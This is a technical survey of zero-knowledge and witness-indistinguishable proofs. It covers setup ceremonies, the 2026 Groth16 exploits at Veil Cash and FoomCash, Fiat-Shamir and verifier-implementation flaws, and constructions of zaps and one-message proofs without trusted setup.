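The usual protection is a ceremony in which several participants generate the parameters together, each contributing secret randomness in turn and then destroying it. Nobody learns the trapdoor as long as at least one participant is honest, so a ceremony with many independent participants is much safer than a single trusted party. Bellare and colleagues doubted in 2016 that this would work in practice. They asked who would take part and why anyone should trust them, since companies had cooperated with the NSA either willingly or under court order. Anyone who takes part and destroys their own secret does not need to trust the other participants, but everyone else has to believe that at least one participant destroyed theirs.

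Groth16, a widely used proof system, needs such a ceremony. Its proofs are only 128 bytes long, which makes them cheap to check on a blockchain. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a ceremony in two phases. The first generates parameters that work for many computations, and the second adapts them to one computation and adds more randomness. In early 2026, attackers and rescuers took money from two services whose operators had never completed the second phase.

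### Veil and Foom

Veil Cash and FoomCash both used Groth16 proofs. Veil Cash was a privacy pool, which let people deposit a fixed sum of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) and later withdraw it without revealing which deposit was theirs. FoomCash was a lottery with private withdrawals. In both, users had to prove they were entitled to the money they withdrew, and a program on the blockchain paid out if the proof passed.

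The Groth16 verifier checks a single equation. One part combines the public statement with a parameter γ, and another combines a piece of the proof with a parameter δ. The parameters have to be independent so that a cheating prover cannot use its piece of the proof to cancel the statement. Both teams used snarkjs, which sets γ and δ to the same placeholder value. A contribution in the second phase is supposed to change δ, but neither team made one. The two parts could then cancel, and anyone could make a passing proof from public data.

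An unidentified person emptied Veil's main pool around February 20, 2026, by withdrawing 0.1 ETH 29 times in one transaction. DefiLlama values the 2.9 ETH at about $5,700. According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, the monitoring arm of the security firm Decurity then took another 2.025 ETH from the remaining pools to protect it, and both Decurity and the person who emptied the main pool later returned what they had taken. zkSecurity gives Veil's loss as 5 ETH in its summary and 2.9 ETH in its detailed account. The larger figure may include the money Decurity rescued.

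Foom lost far more on February 26, though accounts disagree on how much. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. Of this, Decurity took the part on the Ethereum blockchain and returned $1.84 million within hours, and Foom paid it a fee of $100,000. A researcher known as duha, whom zkSecurity identifies as a member of its own team, took the part on the Base blockchain and kept about $320,000 as a bounty, though a spokesperson for duha had announced $330,000. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts more than $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base, while zkSecurity gives two totals, $1.4 million and $1.5 million. The money was in Foom's own tokens, so some of the differences probably come from how each source priced them.

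Foom later described both withdrawals as a rescue by friendly hackers. But Rekt News, which is written anonymously, reports that Foom had publicly challenged hackers to take the tokens on Base, with the words "THE ONLY RULE IS CODE", then demanded 90% back when duha succeeded, and gave way after a public dispute. Like Foom, zkSecurity treats both withdrawals as legitimate, though its connection with duha gives it an interest in that view.

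zkSecurity calls these the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems. Nobody had to break any cryptography or find a retained trapdoor. The flaw was visible from the start to anyone who compared two numbers in the public verification key, but the auditors of Veil had not included the verifier in their review. After the thefts, the firm Dedaub scanned a large number of blockchains for the same error and found no other affected verifiers with significant recent activity or money in them.

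If a ceremony's participants had secretly kept the trapdoor, no such scan could have detected this, because the parameters would look exactly like honest ones. False proofs made with it might also look normal. zkSecurity mentions an earlier flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that would have allowed counterfeiting, and says nobody knows whether anyone exploited it. So the absence of known thefts by trapdoor holders is only weak evidence that ceremonies have worked.

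### Two meanings of "no trusted setup"

Engineers often respond to these risks by choosing a proof system with "no trusted setup", which usually means one with no secret parameters that somebody could keep. Most such systems use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which needs only a public hash function. This choice removes the ceremony and its trapdoor, and would have prevented what happened at Veil and Foom.

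A proof system made non-interactive with Fiat-Shamir is still outside the plain model, because its security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on the blog Cryptography Engineering that designers usually analyse the interactive version carefully, then add that Fiat-Shamir will make it non-interactive if one assumes a random oracle.

The difference affects zero-knowledge as well as soundness. In the random oracle model, the simulator may choose some of the oracle's answers, just as it may choose the shared string. If the hash function is fixed and public, the simulator cannot choose anything, and Goldreich and Oren's theorem applies. A one-message system with a fixed hash function and no shared string is therefore not zero-knowledge in the plain model, except for trivial claims. Its designers have proved zero-knowledge only for an idealised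 version that replaces the hash function with a random oracle.

Soundness is harder to judge. A real hash function has a short public description, so a program can contain a copy of it, while a random oracle has no short description. Green points out that this matters for recursive proofs, which prove that an earlier proof passed its check. The program that checks the earlier proof has to compute the hash function. The random oracle model cannot describe such a program, so a security argument in that model does not cover recursive proofs. Engineers use recursion widely because it can combine many proofs into one.

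### False proofs through the Fiat-Shamir transform

After Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi published their counterexamples to the random oracle method, other researchers found interactive protocols that the Fiat-Shamir transform makes insecure with any hash function. Those protocols all contained parts designed to fail, but in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found the same weakness in a standard system that people were using.

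Their target builds on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The protocol checks a computation written as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The number of layers is the circuit's depth. The statement to be proved is that, for a given circuit C, public input x and output y, there is a secret w for which C(x, w) = y. The verifier starts with the claim about the output, and each stage reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input is left. The prover commits to w but not to the values in between, which saves a great deal of work.

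The verifier first encodes the claimed output as a polynomial and picks a random point r to test it at. The polynomials of two different outputs agree at very few points, so a random r exposes nearly every false claim. In the one-message version, r is a hash of the commitment to w, the input x, the output y and a short digest of the circuit.

The first theorem concerns any hash function and any commitment scheme that circuits can compute. If the hash function needs depth d_h and the commitment needs depth d_c, then the one-message system is unsound whenever it allows circuits of depth

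d ≥ d_c + d_h + a small constant.

An adversary who knows both functions can efficiently construct a circuit, a false claim about its output, and a proof of the claim that always passes. The circuit must contain a copy of the hash function, which lets the adversary make the polynomials for the true and false outputs agree at the point r that the hash function selects. Everything left to show after that step is true, so the prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly.

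The second theorem makes it difficult to avoid this problem by refusing proofs about strange circuits. It applies to any circuit C whose secret input is at least as long as the circuit's digest. For any public input x* and desired output y*, an efficient algorithm can produce a circuit C* that computes the same function as C, together with a passing proof that C* outputs y* on x* for some secret input w, whether or not such a w exists. C* is deeper than C by roughly the depth of the commitment plus a multiple of the hash function's depth, and that multiple grows with the logarithm of the output's length.

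Testing cannot distinguish C from C*, because they give the same output on every input. Soundness therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes. If an AI developer used such a proof system and supplied the circuit for its own model, outsiders would have to inspect the circuit or write it themselves.

The attack requires the adversary to choose the circuit after learning the hash function and the parameters of the commitment scheme. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe fixed circuits that do not depend on either, but these are extremely deep or require further assumptions about the commitment scheme. Systems that use GKR only for a few simple circuits with an obvious standard form seem safe, because the adversary has nowhere to hide anything. The attack also relies on the prover not committing to intermediate values, which is what makes GKR efficient.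 This lets the circuit contain a copy of the hash function without the commitment including that copy's intermediate values.

The proposed defence is to ensure that the circuits cannot compute the hash function. A designer can choose a hash function that needs a deeper circuit than the system allows, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. The company Polyhedra, whose Expander system was vulnerable, introduced such measures after the researchers told it about the attack. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on systems with these restrictions, but say that the security of such systems is an open question.

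### How much the attack matters

Experts disagree about the practical danger. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the attack's circumstances "still highly contrived", but concludes that the result rules out general proofs of security for the transform. Eylon Yogev, co-author of a textbook on proofs built from hash functions, says the attack "could be easily used to actually steal money", in a *Quanta Magazine* passage that Hasnain (2025) reproduces.

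zkSecurity described the exploits of Veil and Foom as the first known exploits of live systems, which implies that by late February 2026, a year after the Fiat-Shamir attack was published, nobody was known to have used it to steal money. This is some comfort to users of an affected system if its operators, not its users, choose the circuits. It is less comforting when the prover supplies the circuit and has a motive to cheat, which is the case that matters to an outsider checking a developer's claims.

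*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) studies the limits of the transform for R1CS, a common way of writing a computation as a system of equations. *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) shows that the transform can be secure without a random oracle for zero-knowledge arguments built from a large family of interactive proofs. The result holds in the standard model, which excludes random oracles but permits a shared string. These arguments are zero-knowledge and take one message, so they still need some setup, by Goldreich and Oren's theorem.

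Designers who want certainty now tend to state exactly what their proofs do and don't cover. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses a computer to check the central part of a soundness proof for a GKR system. The proof covers the interactive protocol with truly random challenges. The software that people run uses Fiat-Shamir, and the paper makes no claim about its security, citing the 2025 attack as a reason for caution.

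### Errors in the verifier

A proof system with perfect soundness in the plain model needs no shared string, ceremony or idealised hash function. But perfect soundness is a property of the verification algorithm as designed. If the program people actually run omits a check, it can accept proofs of false statements that the algorithm would reject.

This happened at Dusk, a blockchain with private transactions whose currency had a total market value of about $60 million. Dusk uses PLONK, another succinct proof system. In PLONK, the prover commits to several polynomials, and the verifier then picks a random point and asks for the polynomials' values there. The verifier must compute every value in the final equation itself or check it against a commitment. In *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK*, Sheoran and Wik found that Dusk's verifier took four values from the prover without checking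 any of them, even though its verification key already contained the commitments needed to do so.

Those four values describe which rules the computation has to obey. A cheating prover could choose everything else arbitrarily and then solve for the one value that balanced the equation. On a private test network, Sheoran and Wik used a forged proof to create 2,000 units of the currency from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to an honest user, whose software confirmed the payment. They reported the flaw on February 13, 2026, and Dusk corrected the code the next day. If anyone had exploited it earlier, the forged money would have been hard to find, because private transactions look alike from outside.

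Auditors examined Dusk's proof software in 2023 and the surrounding system in 2024 but missed the flaw. Sheoran and Wik suggest this was because in textbook PLONK the four values come from public data on the verifier's side, so a reviewer with that version in mind would not expect the prover to supply them. Dusk's engineers had extended the textbook design and had the prover supply the values instead.

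Programmers can also make mistakes when implementing the Fiat-Shamir transform. The program must hash every value the prover sends before computing the challenge that depends on it. If it leaves a value out, a cheating prover can adjust that value after seeing the challenge. Sheoran and Wik found this error in Jellyfish, another PLONK implementation, which hashed only 6 of 15 values. Rekt News reports that they found similar errors in six systems for proving the execution of arbitrary programs, including Expander. To show how serious the errors were, they challenged readers to produce a passing proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, although no counterexample exists. Each fix took one or two lines of code, and no money was lost. The attack of Khovratovich and colleagues is different because it works even when the program hashes everything it should.

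A one-message WI proof in the plain model has no challenges to hash, so its programmers cannot make this mistake. They can still forget to check a value, as Dusk's programmers did. Sheoran and Wik propose checking, for every value in a proof, that the verifier either computes it or ties it to a commitment. Outsiders can also write their own verifiers from the published specification, since checking a proof requires no secrets. A forged proof would then have to pass several programs, and if one of them omitted a check, its result would differ from the others'.

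## How to build a witness-indistinguishable proof with no setup

Cryptographers removed the setup in stages. In 2000, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor replaced the trusted string with a random message from the verifier. Boaz Barak, Shien Jin Ong and Salil Vadhan removed that message in 2003, but they needed an unusual assumption. In 2006, Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai found a construction whose soundness needs no assumption.

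### Zaps: a random message from the verifier

A zap is a WI proof with two messages. The verifier sends a random string ρ, and the prover replies with a proof π. In *Zaps and Their Applications*, Dwork and Naor require one ρ to work for any number of statements, including statements the prover chooses after seeing ρ. The verifier has no secrets, so anyone who knows ρ can check π. Once ρ is public, each proof takes only one message.

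The construction starts from a one-message zero-knowledge proof that needs a truly random shared string σ, such as the one by Feige, Lapidot and Shamir. The prover and verifier must produce σ without trusting each other. If the verifier chooses σ, it may pick a string under which proofs leak the witness. Suppose instead that the verifier sends a string B, the prover answers with a string C, and they use σ = B ⊕ C, which has a 1 wherever B and C differ and a 0 elsewhere. The prover can then cheat by running the simulator on a false statement, which may give it a string σ′ and a passing proof, and announcing C = B ⊕ σ′.

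Dwork and Naor let the prover choose C, but make it use the same C many times:

1. The verifier sends m random blocks B₁, …, Bₘ, each as long as a shared string.
2. The prover picks one random string C and computes σⱼ = Bⱼ ⊕ C for every block. It sends C and m proofs of the statement, one under each σⱼ.
3. The verifier recomputes the strings and accepts if all m proofs pass.

For example, if the blocks are 0110 and 1011, then C = 1100 produces the strings 1010 and 0111. A cheating prover can control one string but not the others. To make σ₁ equal to 0000, it has to choose C = 0110, which makes σ₂ equal to 1101.

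A counting argument shows that this is enough for soundness. For any false statement, let q be an upper bound on the fraction of strings σ under which a passing proof exists. Fix a false statement and a string C. Because the blocks are random and independent, so are the σⱼ, and the chance that all m of them allow a false proof is at most q^m. If statements have n bits and C has ℓ bits, there are at most 2^(n+ℓ) combinations of a statement and a C. The chance that ρ allows any false proof at all is therefore at most

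2^(n+ℓ) × q^m.

Suppose that n and ℓ are both 1,000 and q is 2^−20. With 102 blocks, the bound is 2^2000 × 2^−2040 = 2^−40. The bound does not depend on the prover's computing power, because it covers every false proof that exists, including those nobody could find. It also covers all false statements at once, so the prover gains nothing by choosing the statement after seeing ρ.

Secrecy has to hold for every ρ, including any that a dishonest verifier designs. The prover picks C at random, so each σⱼ on its own is a random string, whatever Bⱼ is. The strings are not independent, because σ₁ ⊕ σ₂ always equals B₁ ⊕ B₂. A simulator that needs to choose every σⱼ would therefore fail, but changing the witness in one proof at a time still proves WI, as it does for parallel sessions.

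If some efficient test could detect the change in proof number j, an attacker could use it against the original one-message system. The attacker receives a random string τ and a proof under τ, and tries to tell which witness produced the proof. It sets C = Bⱼ ⊕ τ, so that σⱼ = τ, and puts the proof it received in position j. It makes the other m − 1 proofs itself, which it can do because it is allowed to know both witnesses. The result looks exactly like a zap, so running the test on it helps to identify the witness. This contradicts the original system's WI, which follows from its zero-knowledge property.

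The original system can be built if suitable trapdoor permutations exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key, and the RSA function is the best-known candidate. Only the secrecy of the zap depends on this assumption. Conversely, Dwork and Naor prove that if every such statement has a zap and one-way functions exist, then one-message zero-knowledge proofs with a shared random string exist. Their proof uses the OR construction with a pseudorandom generator.

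If a regulator published ρ for all AI developers to use, no choice of ρ could break the WI of their proofs. This improves on a shared string whose trapdoor might expose the witness. But outsiders other than the regulator would still have to trust that ρ was random. A dishonest regulator could run the simulator m times on a false statement, publish the resulting strings as the blocks, and give the matching proofs to the developer. The developer would then announce an all-zero C, and every proof would pass.

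### Replacing the random message with a fixed list

Almost every ρ is safe. In the example above, all but a 2^−40 fraction allow no proof of any false statement. Dwork and Naor point out that for each statement length, some ρ must give perfect soundness, and a designer could in principle write it into the protocol. But the counting argument does not identify such a ρ, and nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that a given ρ is safe.

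In *Derandomization in Cryptography*, Barak, Ong and Vadhan (2005) use a short public list of messages r₁, …, rₘ and require the prover to answer all of them. This avoids having to find a single message under which no false statement has a passing proof. Instead, each false statement must have at least one message in the list under which it has no passing proof. For example, suppose one false statement has passing proofs under r₁ and r₃ but not r₂, and another has them under r₂ but not r₁ or r₃. A cheating prover fails with both statements because it must answer every message.

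The prover and the verifier each compute the list, so the prover's answers are the only message. Since the verifier flips no coins and every false statement fails at some entry, the proof system is perfectly sound. It is witness-indistinguishable because the zap is witness-indistinguishable for every first message, even when sessions run in parallel.

The list comes from a hitting set generator, an algorithm that uses no randomness. The list must contain a passing string for every test of limited size that more than half of all strings pass. Each false statement defines one test, and a string r passes if no proof π would make the zap's verifier accept that statement with r. Running the test directly would mean searching through all possible proofs, but a single accepted π is enough to show that r fails. Complexity theorists call such tests co-nondeterministic, and the generator has to work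 against all of them up to a certain size.

A hitting set generator may take longer to run than the tests it is built for. Barak and colleagues can use one because the size of their tests depends on the running time of the honest zap verifier, which the designer knows in advance, and not on how long a cheating prover computes. A cryptographic generator would not work here because it has to run quickly while fooling adversaries who have much more time, and a test that may guess the seed can always rerun the generator and recognise its output.

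Miltersen and Vinodchandran had earlier constructed a suitable generator under an assumption about the class E, the problems solvable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. The assumption is that some problem in E requires nondeterministic circuits of size at least 2^(εn), for some constant ε > 0. A nondeterministic circuit receives a hint along with its input, and it accepts the input if at least one possible hint makes it output yes. A different circuit can be used for each input length. The assumption therefore means that some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits receive hints and are tailored to each input length.

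Barak and colleagues call this assumption strong but plausible. It extends the belief that exponentially long computations do not all have short proofs of correctness. Its support is mostly philosophical, whereas the case for the hardness of factoring rests mainly on many failed attempts to factor quickly. The designer does not have to search for a hard problem, because if any problem in E is hard enough, then so is deciding whether a given program outputs 1 within t steps.

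Groth and colleagues object that if the assumption were false, there might be no efficient way to demonstrate it. Soundness depends on the assumption, and if it fails, some false statement may have a passing proof under every entry on the list. However, the assumption is a fixed mathematical claim, so an adversary with faster computers cannot make it false. A practical difficulty is that the length of the list depends on ε, whose value nobody knows. The construction mainly showed that one-message WI proofs are plausible, and Barak and colleagues hoped it would lead to efficient ones for specific problems.

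### Commitment keys that look alike

The construction of Groth and colleagues uses different mathematics. It takes place in a group whose number of elements is a large prime p. Every element is a power g^a of a fixed element g, with exponents counted modulo p. Multiplying two elements adds their exponents, but ordinary computers have no practical way to recover a from g^a. The group also has a pairing, a function e with

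e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

The pairing lets anyone multiply two hidden exponents. The result lies in a different group, so they can do this only once.

A commitment key contains two further elements, f and h, and a triple (u, v, z) with u = f^a, v = h^b and z = g^c. To commit to a number k, the sender picks random exponents r and t and publishes the triple

(u^k × f^r, v^k × h^t, z^k × g^(r+t)).

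We define the gap of a triple (f^i, h^j, g^l) as l − i − j modulo p. The gap of the key is d = c − a − b. In the commitment, r and t cancel, leaving a gap of k × d. If d is not 0, the commitment's gap determines k, so the key is perfectly binding. If d is 0, the commitment's gap is 0 for every k, and the key is perfectly hiding.

This example uses p = 11 and shows only the exponents. The key (3, 4, 7) has gap 0. Committing to 1 with r = 2 and t = 5 gives (5, 9, 3), where the last entry is 7 + 2 + 5 = 14, or 3 modulo 11. Committing to 0 with r = 5 and t = 9 gives the same triple, so the sender could open it either way. With the key (3, 4, 8), which has gap 1, every commitment to 1 has gap 1 and every commitment to 0 has gap 0, so no triple can be a commitment to both.

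Under the Decision Linear assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell whether the gap is 0. More exactly, given f, h, g, f^i and h^j for random i and j, no efficient algorithm can distinguish g^(i+j) from a random power of g with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers often use a simpler assumption, decisional Diffie-Hellman, under which g^(ab) looks random to someone who sees g^a and g^b. That assumption fails in groups with a pairing, because anyone can compare e(g^a, g^b) with e(g, g^(ab)).

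### Proving a computation with these commitments

To prove a statement, the prover writes it as a circuit that outputs 1 on some secret input. The circuit consists of NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Any computation on bits can be built from these gates. The prover commits to the bit on every wire and then must show that each committed value is 0 or 1 and that each gate follows its rule.

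The gates reduce to the same task as the wires. If a gate has inputs b₀ and b₁ and output b₂, then

b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ − 2

is 0 or 1 when b₂ is correct, and some other number when it is not. For inputs 1 and 1, the correct output 0 makes the sum 0, while the wrong output 1 makes it 2. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside, so anyone can compute a commitment to this sum from the three wire commitments. The prover only ever has to show that a commitment contains 0 or 1.

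Under a binding key, a commitment contains 0 if its gap is 0. It contains 1 if dividing the commitment by the key's triple makes the gap 0. The prover must show that at least one of these two gaps is 0, without revealing which. Because the group's size p is prime, this is true exactly when the product of the gaps is 0 modulo p. With a composite size such as 77, the product could be 0 even if neither gap were, since 7 × 11 is 0 modulo 77. The prover sends six group elements as the proof, and the verifier uses the pairing to check the product. Groth and colleagues prove that this proof is perfectly sound and perfectly WI.

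The prover commits to the output wire's value with the key's own triple, which anyone can recognise as a commitment to 1. If the key is binding, the committed bits describe a correct run of the circuit that outputs 1, so the statement is true.

### Two keys of which one must bind

With no setup, the prover has to choose the key, and it could choose a hiding one and keep a and b as a trapdoor. Groth and colleagues therefore have the prover work with two keys:

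K = (u, v, z) and K′ = (u, v, z × g).

The extra factor g makes the gap of K′ larger than the gap of K by 1, so the two gaps cannot both be 0. The prover makes one complete proof, π₁, under K and another, π₂, under K′. The verifier can derive K′ from K, so it knows that at least one key is binding, though it does not learn which. A proof under a binding key cannot pass unless the statement is true.

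This argument holds only if the group is genuine, and the prover chooses the group. The verifier therefore has to check that p is prime, that the pairing is real, and that neither f nor h is the identity element. Groth and colleagues describe a family of elliptic curves for which anyone can make these checks.

Soundness relies only on this algebra. It would survive the discovery of a fast algorithm for every problem that cryptographers consider hard. Secrecy relies on the Decision Linear assumption. An honest prover chooses K with gap 0, so that K is hiding and K′ is binding. To show that nobody can tell w₁ from w₂, the security argument goes from one to the other in four steps:

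| | Gap of K | Gap of K′ | Witness in π₁ | Witness in π₂ | Why no efficient test detects the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | w₁ | w₁ | |
| Step 1 | 0 | 1 | w₂ | w₁ | K is hiding |
| Step 2 | −1 | 0 | w₂ | w₁ | Decision Linear |
| Step 3 | −1 | 0 | w₂ | w₂ | K′ is hiding |
| Step 4 | 0 | 1 | w₂ | w₂ | Decision Linear |

Even a computer with unlimited power could not detect the changes in steps 1 and 3. Under a hiding key, a simulator without any witness can produce proofs with exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the distribution cannot depend on the witness. We cannot change the witness in π₂ at the start because K′ is binding then. Step 2 lowers both gaps by 1, which makes K′ hiding and K binding.

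The Decision Linear assumption, unlike the assumption about E, can be refuted by running an algorithm that repeatedly tells the two kinds of key apart. The proofs are also much shorter than in the earlier constructions, though their length still grows in proportion to the number of gates.

### What a quantum computer could do

A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms with Shor's algorithm, and this would expose the witness. Write f = g^α and h = g^β. Groth and colleagues base their commitments on an encryption scheme whose secret key is the pair (α, β). Anyone who has these two numbers can take a triple (A, B, D) and compute

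D × A^(−1/α) × B^(−1/β),

which equals g raised to the triple's gap. The result is 1 if the gap is 0. Applied to the commitments under the binding key, this calculation reveals the bit on every wire, including the secret input.

A published proof of this kind therefore contains an encrypted copy of the witness, which an attacker can save until a machine exists that can decrypt it. If an AI developer proved statements about its model this way, the proofs would contain the model's weights in encrypted form. The developer would have to judge whether the weights will still be worth protecting by the time someone can decrypt them.

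The same quantum computer could not prove a false statement, because no valid proof of one exists, so outsiders could still rely on both old and new proofs. Groth16, which also uses pairings, has the opposite weakness. Its proofs hide the witness even from someone with unlimited computing power, but a quantum computer could calculate the trapdoor from the public parameters and then forge proofs.

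Whether quantum computers threaten the secrecy of Barak and colleagues' construction depends on its trapdoor permutation. The known candidates they mention rest on RSA or factoring, which Shor's algorithm also breaks, so old proofs could lose their secrecy. Quantum computers don't affect the soundness assumption, which concerns a fixed list and ordinary circuits.

### Newer zaps from lattices and Diffie-Hellman

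Researchers who want protection against quantum computers mostly use learning with errors (LWE), a problem that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The assumption that LWE is hard is called a lattice assumption because LWE is connected to problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. One-message zero-knowledge systems based on LWE exist, but Dwork and Naor's construction does not turn them into zaps because it requires a system that both has statistical soundness and uses a uniformly random string.

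The lattice systems provide either statistical soundness or a uniformly random string, but not both. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) gives a version of each kind, assuming that LWE is hard for quantum computers. The statistically sound version needs a common reference string that someone has to generate in a particular way. The version that uses a uniformly random string is only computationally sound, so proofs of false statements may exist under every string. The fraction q in the counting argument can then be 1, in which case q^m does not shrink however many blocks the verifier sends.

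Later zaps therefore use a different argument for soundness. In the lattice construction that Bradley and colleagues published in 2024, the verifier sends a key, which the prover may alter in only a limited number of ways. To prove security, we imagine a verifier that guesses the alteration in advance and prepares its key so that this alteration makes the key binding. The prover can't see the guess, so if there are N possible alterations, the guess is right about once in N attempts, and in those cases the prover cannot cheat.

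A dishonest verifier could prepare its key in the same way in a real session and read the witness if its guess was right. N must therefore be large enough that this almost never happens. But a larger N makes the cases that the soundness argument can use rarer, so the argument needs LWE to be harder. Bradley and colleagues let N grow slightly faster than any polynomial and make a correspondingly stronger assumption than usual about the hardness of LWE.

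Such constructions used to depend on the details of a specific zero-knowledge system. *From NIZK Arguments to ZAPs, Generically* (Banerjee, Waters and Wu, 2026) gives a method that works for any one-message zero-knowledge argument with a uniformly random string, provided the argument is hard enough to break. As in Dwork and Naor's zap, the shared string combines a random string from the verifier with a string C from the prover. But the prover must produce C with a new tool, a "sometimes-constricting generator", and prove that it did.

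For an honest prover, C is almost perfectly random, which protects the witness. In the security argument, the verifier uses specially prepared parameters and a guess at C. The guess matches the prover's C with a tiny probability μ, and when it does, the verifier can make the shared string an honestly generated one. A prover who cheats in the zap with probability δ would then cheat in the original system with probability about μ × δ. So the original system has to resist attacks that succeed even that rarely, which is again a stronger requirement than usual.

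Banerjee and colleagues build the generator from either LWE or decisional Diffie-Hellman in groups without a pairing. Combined with existing zero-knowledge arguments, the generator gives the known zaps from each assumption and some from new combinations of assumptions. If the original argument hides the witness even from someone with unlimited computing power, so does the zap. But these zaps are all two-message arguments, so their soundness depends on the assumption too. A quantum computer could forge proofs in the Diffie-Hellman versions but, as far as anyone knows, not in the LWE versions.

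Lattice arguments can also hide more than WI requires. *Witness Semantic Security* constructs a two-message argument that hides even partial information about the witness, assuming LWE is extremely hard.

### Whether lattices give a one-message proof

No one-message, perfectly sound WI proof from standard lattice assumptions alone appears to be known. The examples of one-message, perfectly sound WI proofs that Ilango gave in 2025 rely on pairings, on trapdoor permutations plus the assumption about E, or on program obfuscation. The lattice results of 2024 and 2026 are all two-message arguments.

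The methods for removing the verifier's message do not carry over easily. The list of Barak and colleagues works only if, for each false statement, most first messages allow no passing proof. A zap that is only an argument doesn't guarantee this, so every message on the list might allow a proof of a false statement to pass. The two-key method needs a simple public operation that turns any hiding key into a binding one. Adding 1 to the gap does this in the pairing construction, where nearly all keys are binding, but in the lattice system that Bradley and colleagues start from, nearly all keys are hiding. Groth and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own earlier proof system and had to design a new one to make the method work.

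Obfuscation may offer a way round this. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. *ZAPs and Non-Interactive Witness Indistinguishability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2014) constructs zaps from an obfuscator and one-way functions. Combining these zaps with the assumption about E gives one-message proofs. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) points out that the obfuscators built so far from well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers, and studies a lattice-based alternative. If an obfuscator of that kind turns out to be secure, a one-message proof could keep its witness secret from quantum computers, though its perfect soundness would still depend on the assumption about E.

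## Effectively zero-knowledge proofs: more secrecy, still no setup

A well-made Sudoku has exactly one solution, so a witness-indistinguishable proof that the puzzle is solvable is allowed to reveal the solution. In 2025 Rahul Ilango, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how a one-message, perfectly sound proof without setup could keep such a solution secret. Goldreich and Oren's theorem implies that a proof of this kind has no simulator, so it cannot be zero-knowledge. Ilango's weaker requirement is that a chosen logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, has no short proof that the simulator doesn't exist.

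### An attack as a certificate

The construction builds on the OR proof of Feige, Lapidot and Shamir. *Towards Non-Interactive Witness Hiding* (Kuykendall and Zhandry, 2020) gave a new analysis of a version in which the prover shows φ by making a one-message WI proof of "φ or ψ", where the side fact ψ is a fixed false statement. A valid proof still establishes φ, but the usual argument for secrecy fails because ψ has no witness.

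Another argument, by Kuykendall and Zhandry, supposes that an attacker can use these proofs to solve puzzles that are otherwise too hard to solve. If ψ were true, someone with a witness for ψ could make the proofs without solving the puzzles. By WI, the attacker could not tell the difference and would still extract solutions, so the puzzles would not be hard. The attacker's success therefore certifies that ψ is false. If every false ψ had such an attacker, every false statement would have a short certificate of its falsity, but complexity theorists widely believe that some false statements have none. Under a somewhat stronger form of that belief, at least one false ψ must make the proofs safe.

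The argument does not identify this ψ, and the right choice may depend on the kind of puzzle. Kuykendall and Zhandry saw their results as strong evidence that one-message witness-hiding proofs exist, but they had no concrete scheme they could prove secure. Ilango's main new step was to ask in which logical system an attack would count as a proof that ψ is false, and to choose a ψ with no short refutation in that system.

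### A simulator that the axioms cannot rule out

Here, a logical system L is any fast procedure that checks proofs and accepts only proofs of true statements. ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, is an example if it proves nothing false. A designer can add axioms to ZFC, such as the assumption that factoring is hard.

Let λ be the maximum length of the claims, and let X_λ be the statement

"some circuit of size at most s(λ) simulates the prover on all true claims up to length λ".

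Here s is a polynomial, and the simulation must pass every test of size up to t(λ), where t grows faster than any polynomial. Classical zero-knowledge requires X_λ to be true. A prover is effectively zero-knowledge to L if L has no proof of length t(λ) or less that X_λ is false. Ilango's main definition is worded differently but is essentially equivalent.

To build such a prover, the designer writes claims as logical formulas. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, and those values are the witness. For each λ, the designer needs an unsatisfiable formula ψ_λ that a fast algorithm can write down but whose unsatisfiability has no short proof in L. To prove that a formula φ is satisfiable, the prover sends a WI proof that φ or ψ_λ is satisfiable. If ψ_λ were satisfiable, a simulator could store the satisfying values and use them as its witness for every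 φ. A proof in L that no simulator exists would therefore also show that ψ_λ is unsatisfiable, so it cannot be short.

This reasoning relies on WI, so ψ_λ must stay hard to refute even if L gains an axiom stating that the WI system is secure. WI alone would still allow the prover to print the Sudoku's solution. Since ψ_λ has no witness, that solution is the only witness for "φ or ψ_λ", and WI doesn't hide a witness when there is only one. The extra condition prevents this leak. A WI system that printed the witness whenever the second clause was ψ_λ would be secure only if ψ_λ is unsatisfiable, so the new axiom would give L a short refutation of ψ_λ, which the condition forbids.

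This is consistent with Goldreich and Oren's theorem, which implies that either the verifier is not perfectly sound or the prover has no simulator. L can prove this either-or statement. In fact the verifier is perfectly sound, so there is no simulator. But L would have to prove that the verifier is sound before it could conclude this, and that requires proving that ψ_λ is unsatisfiable.

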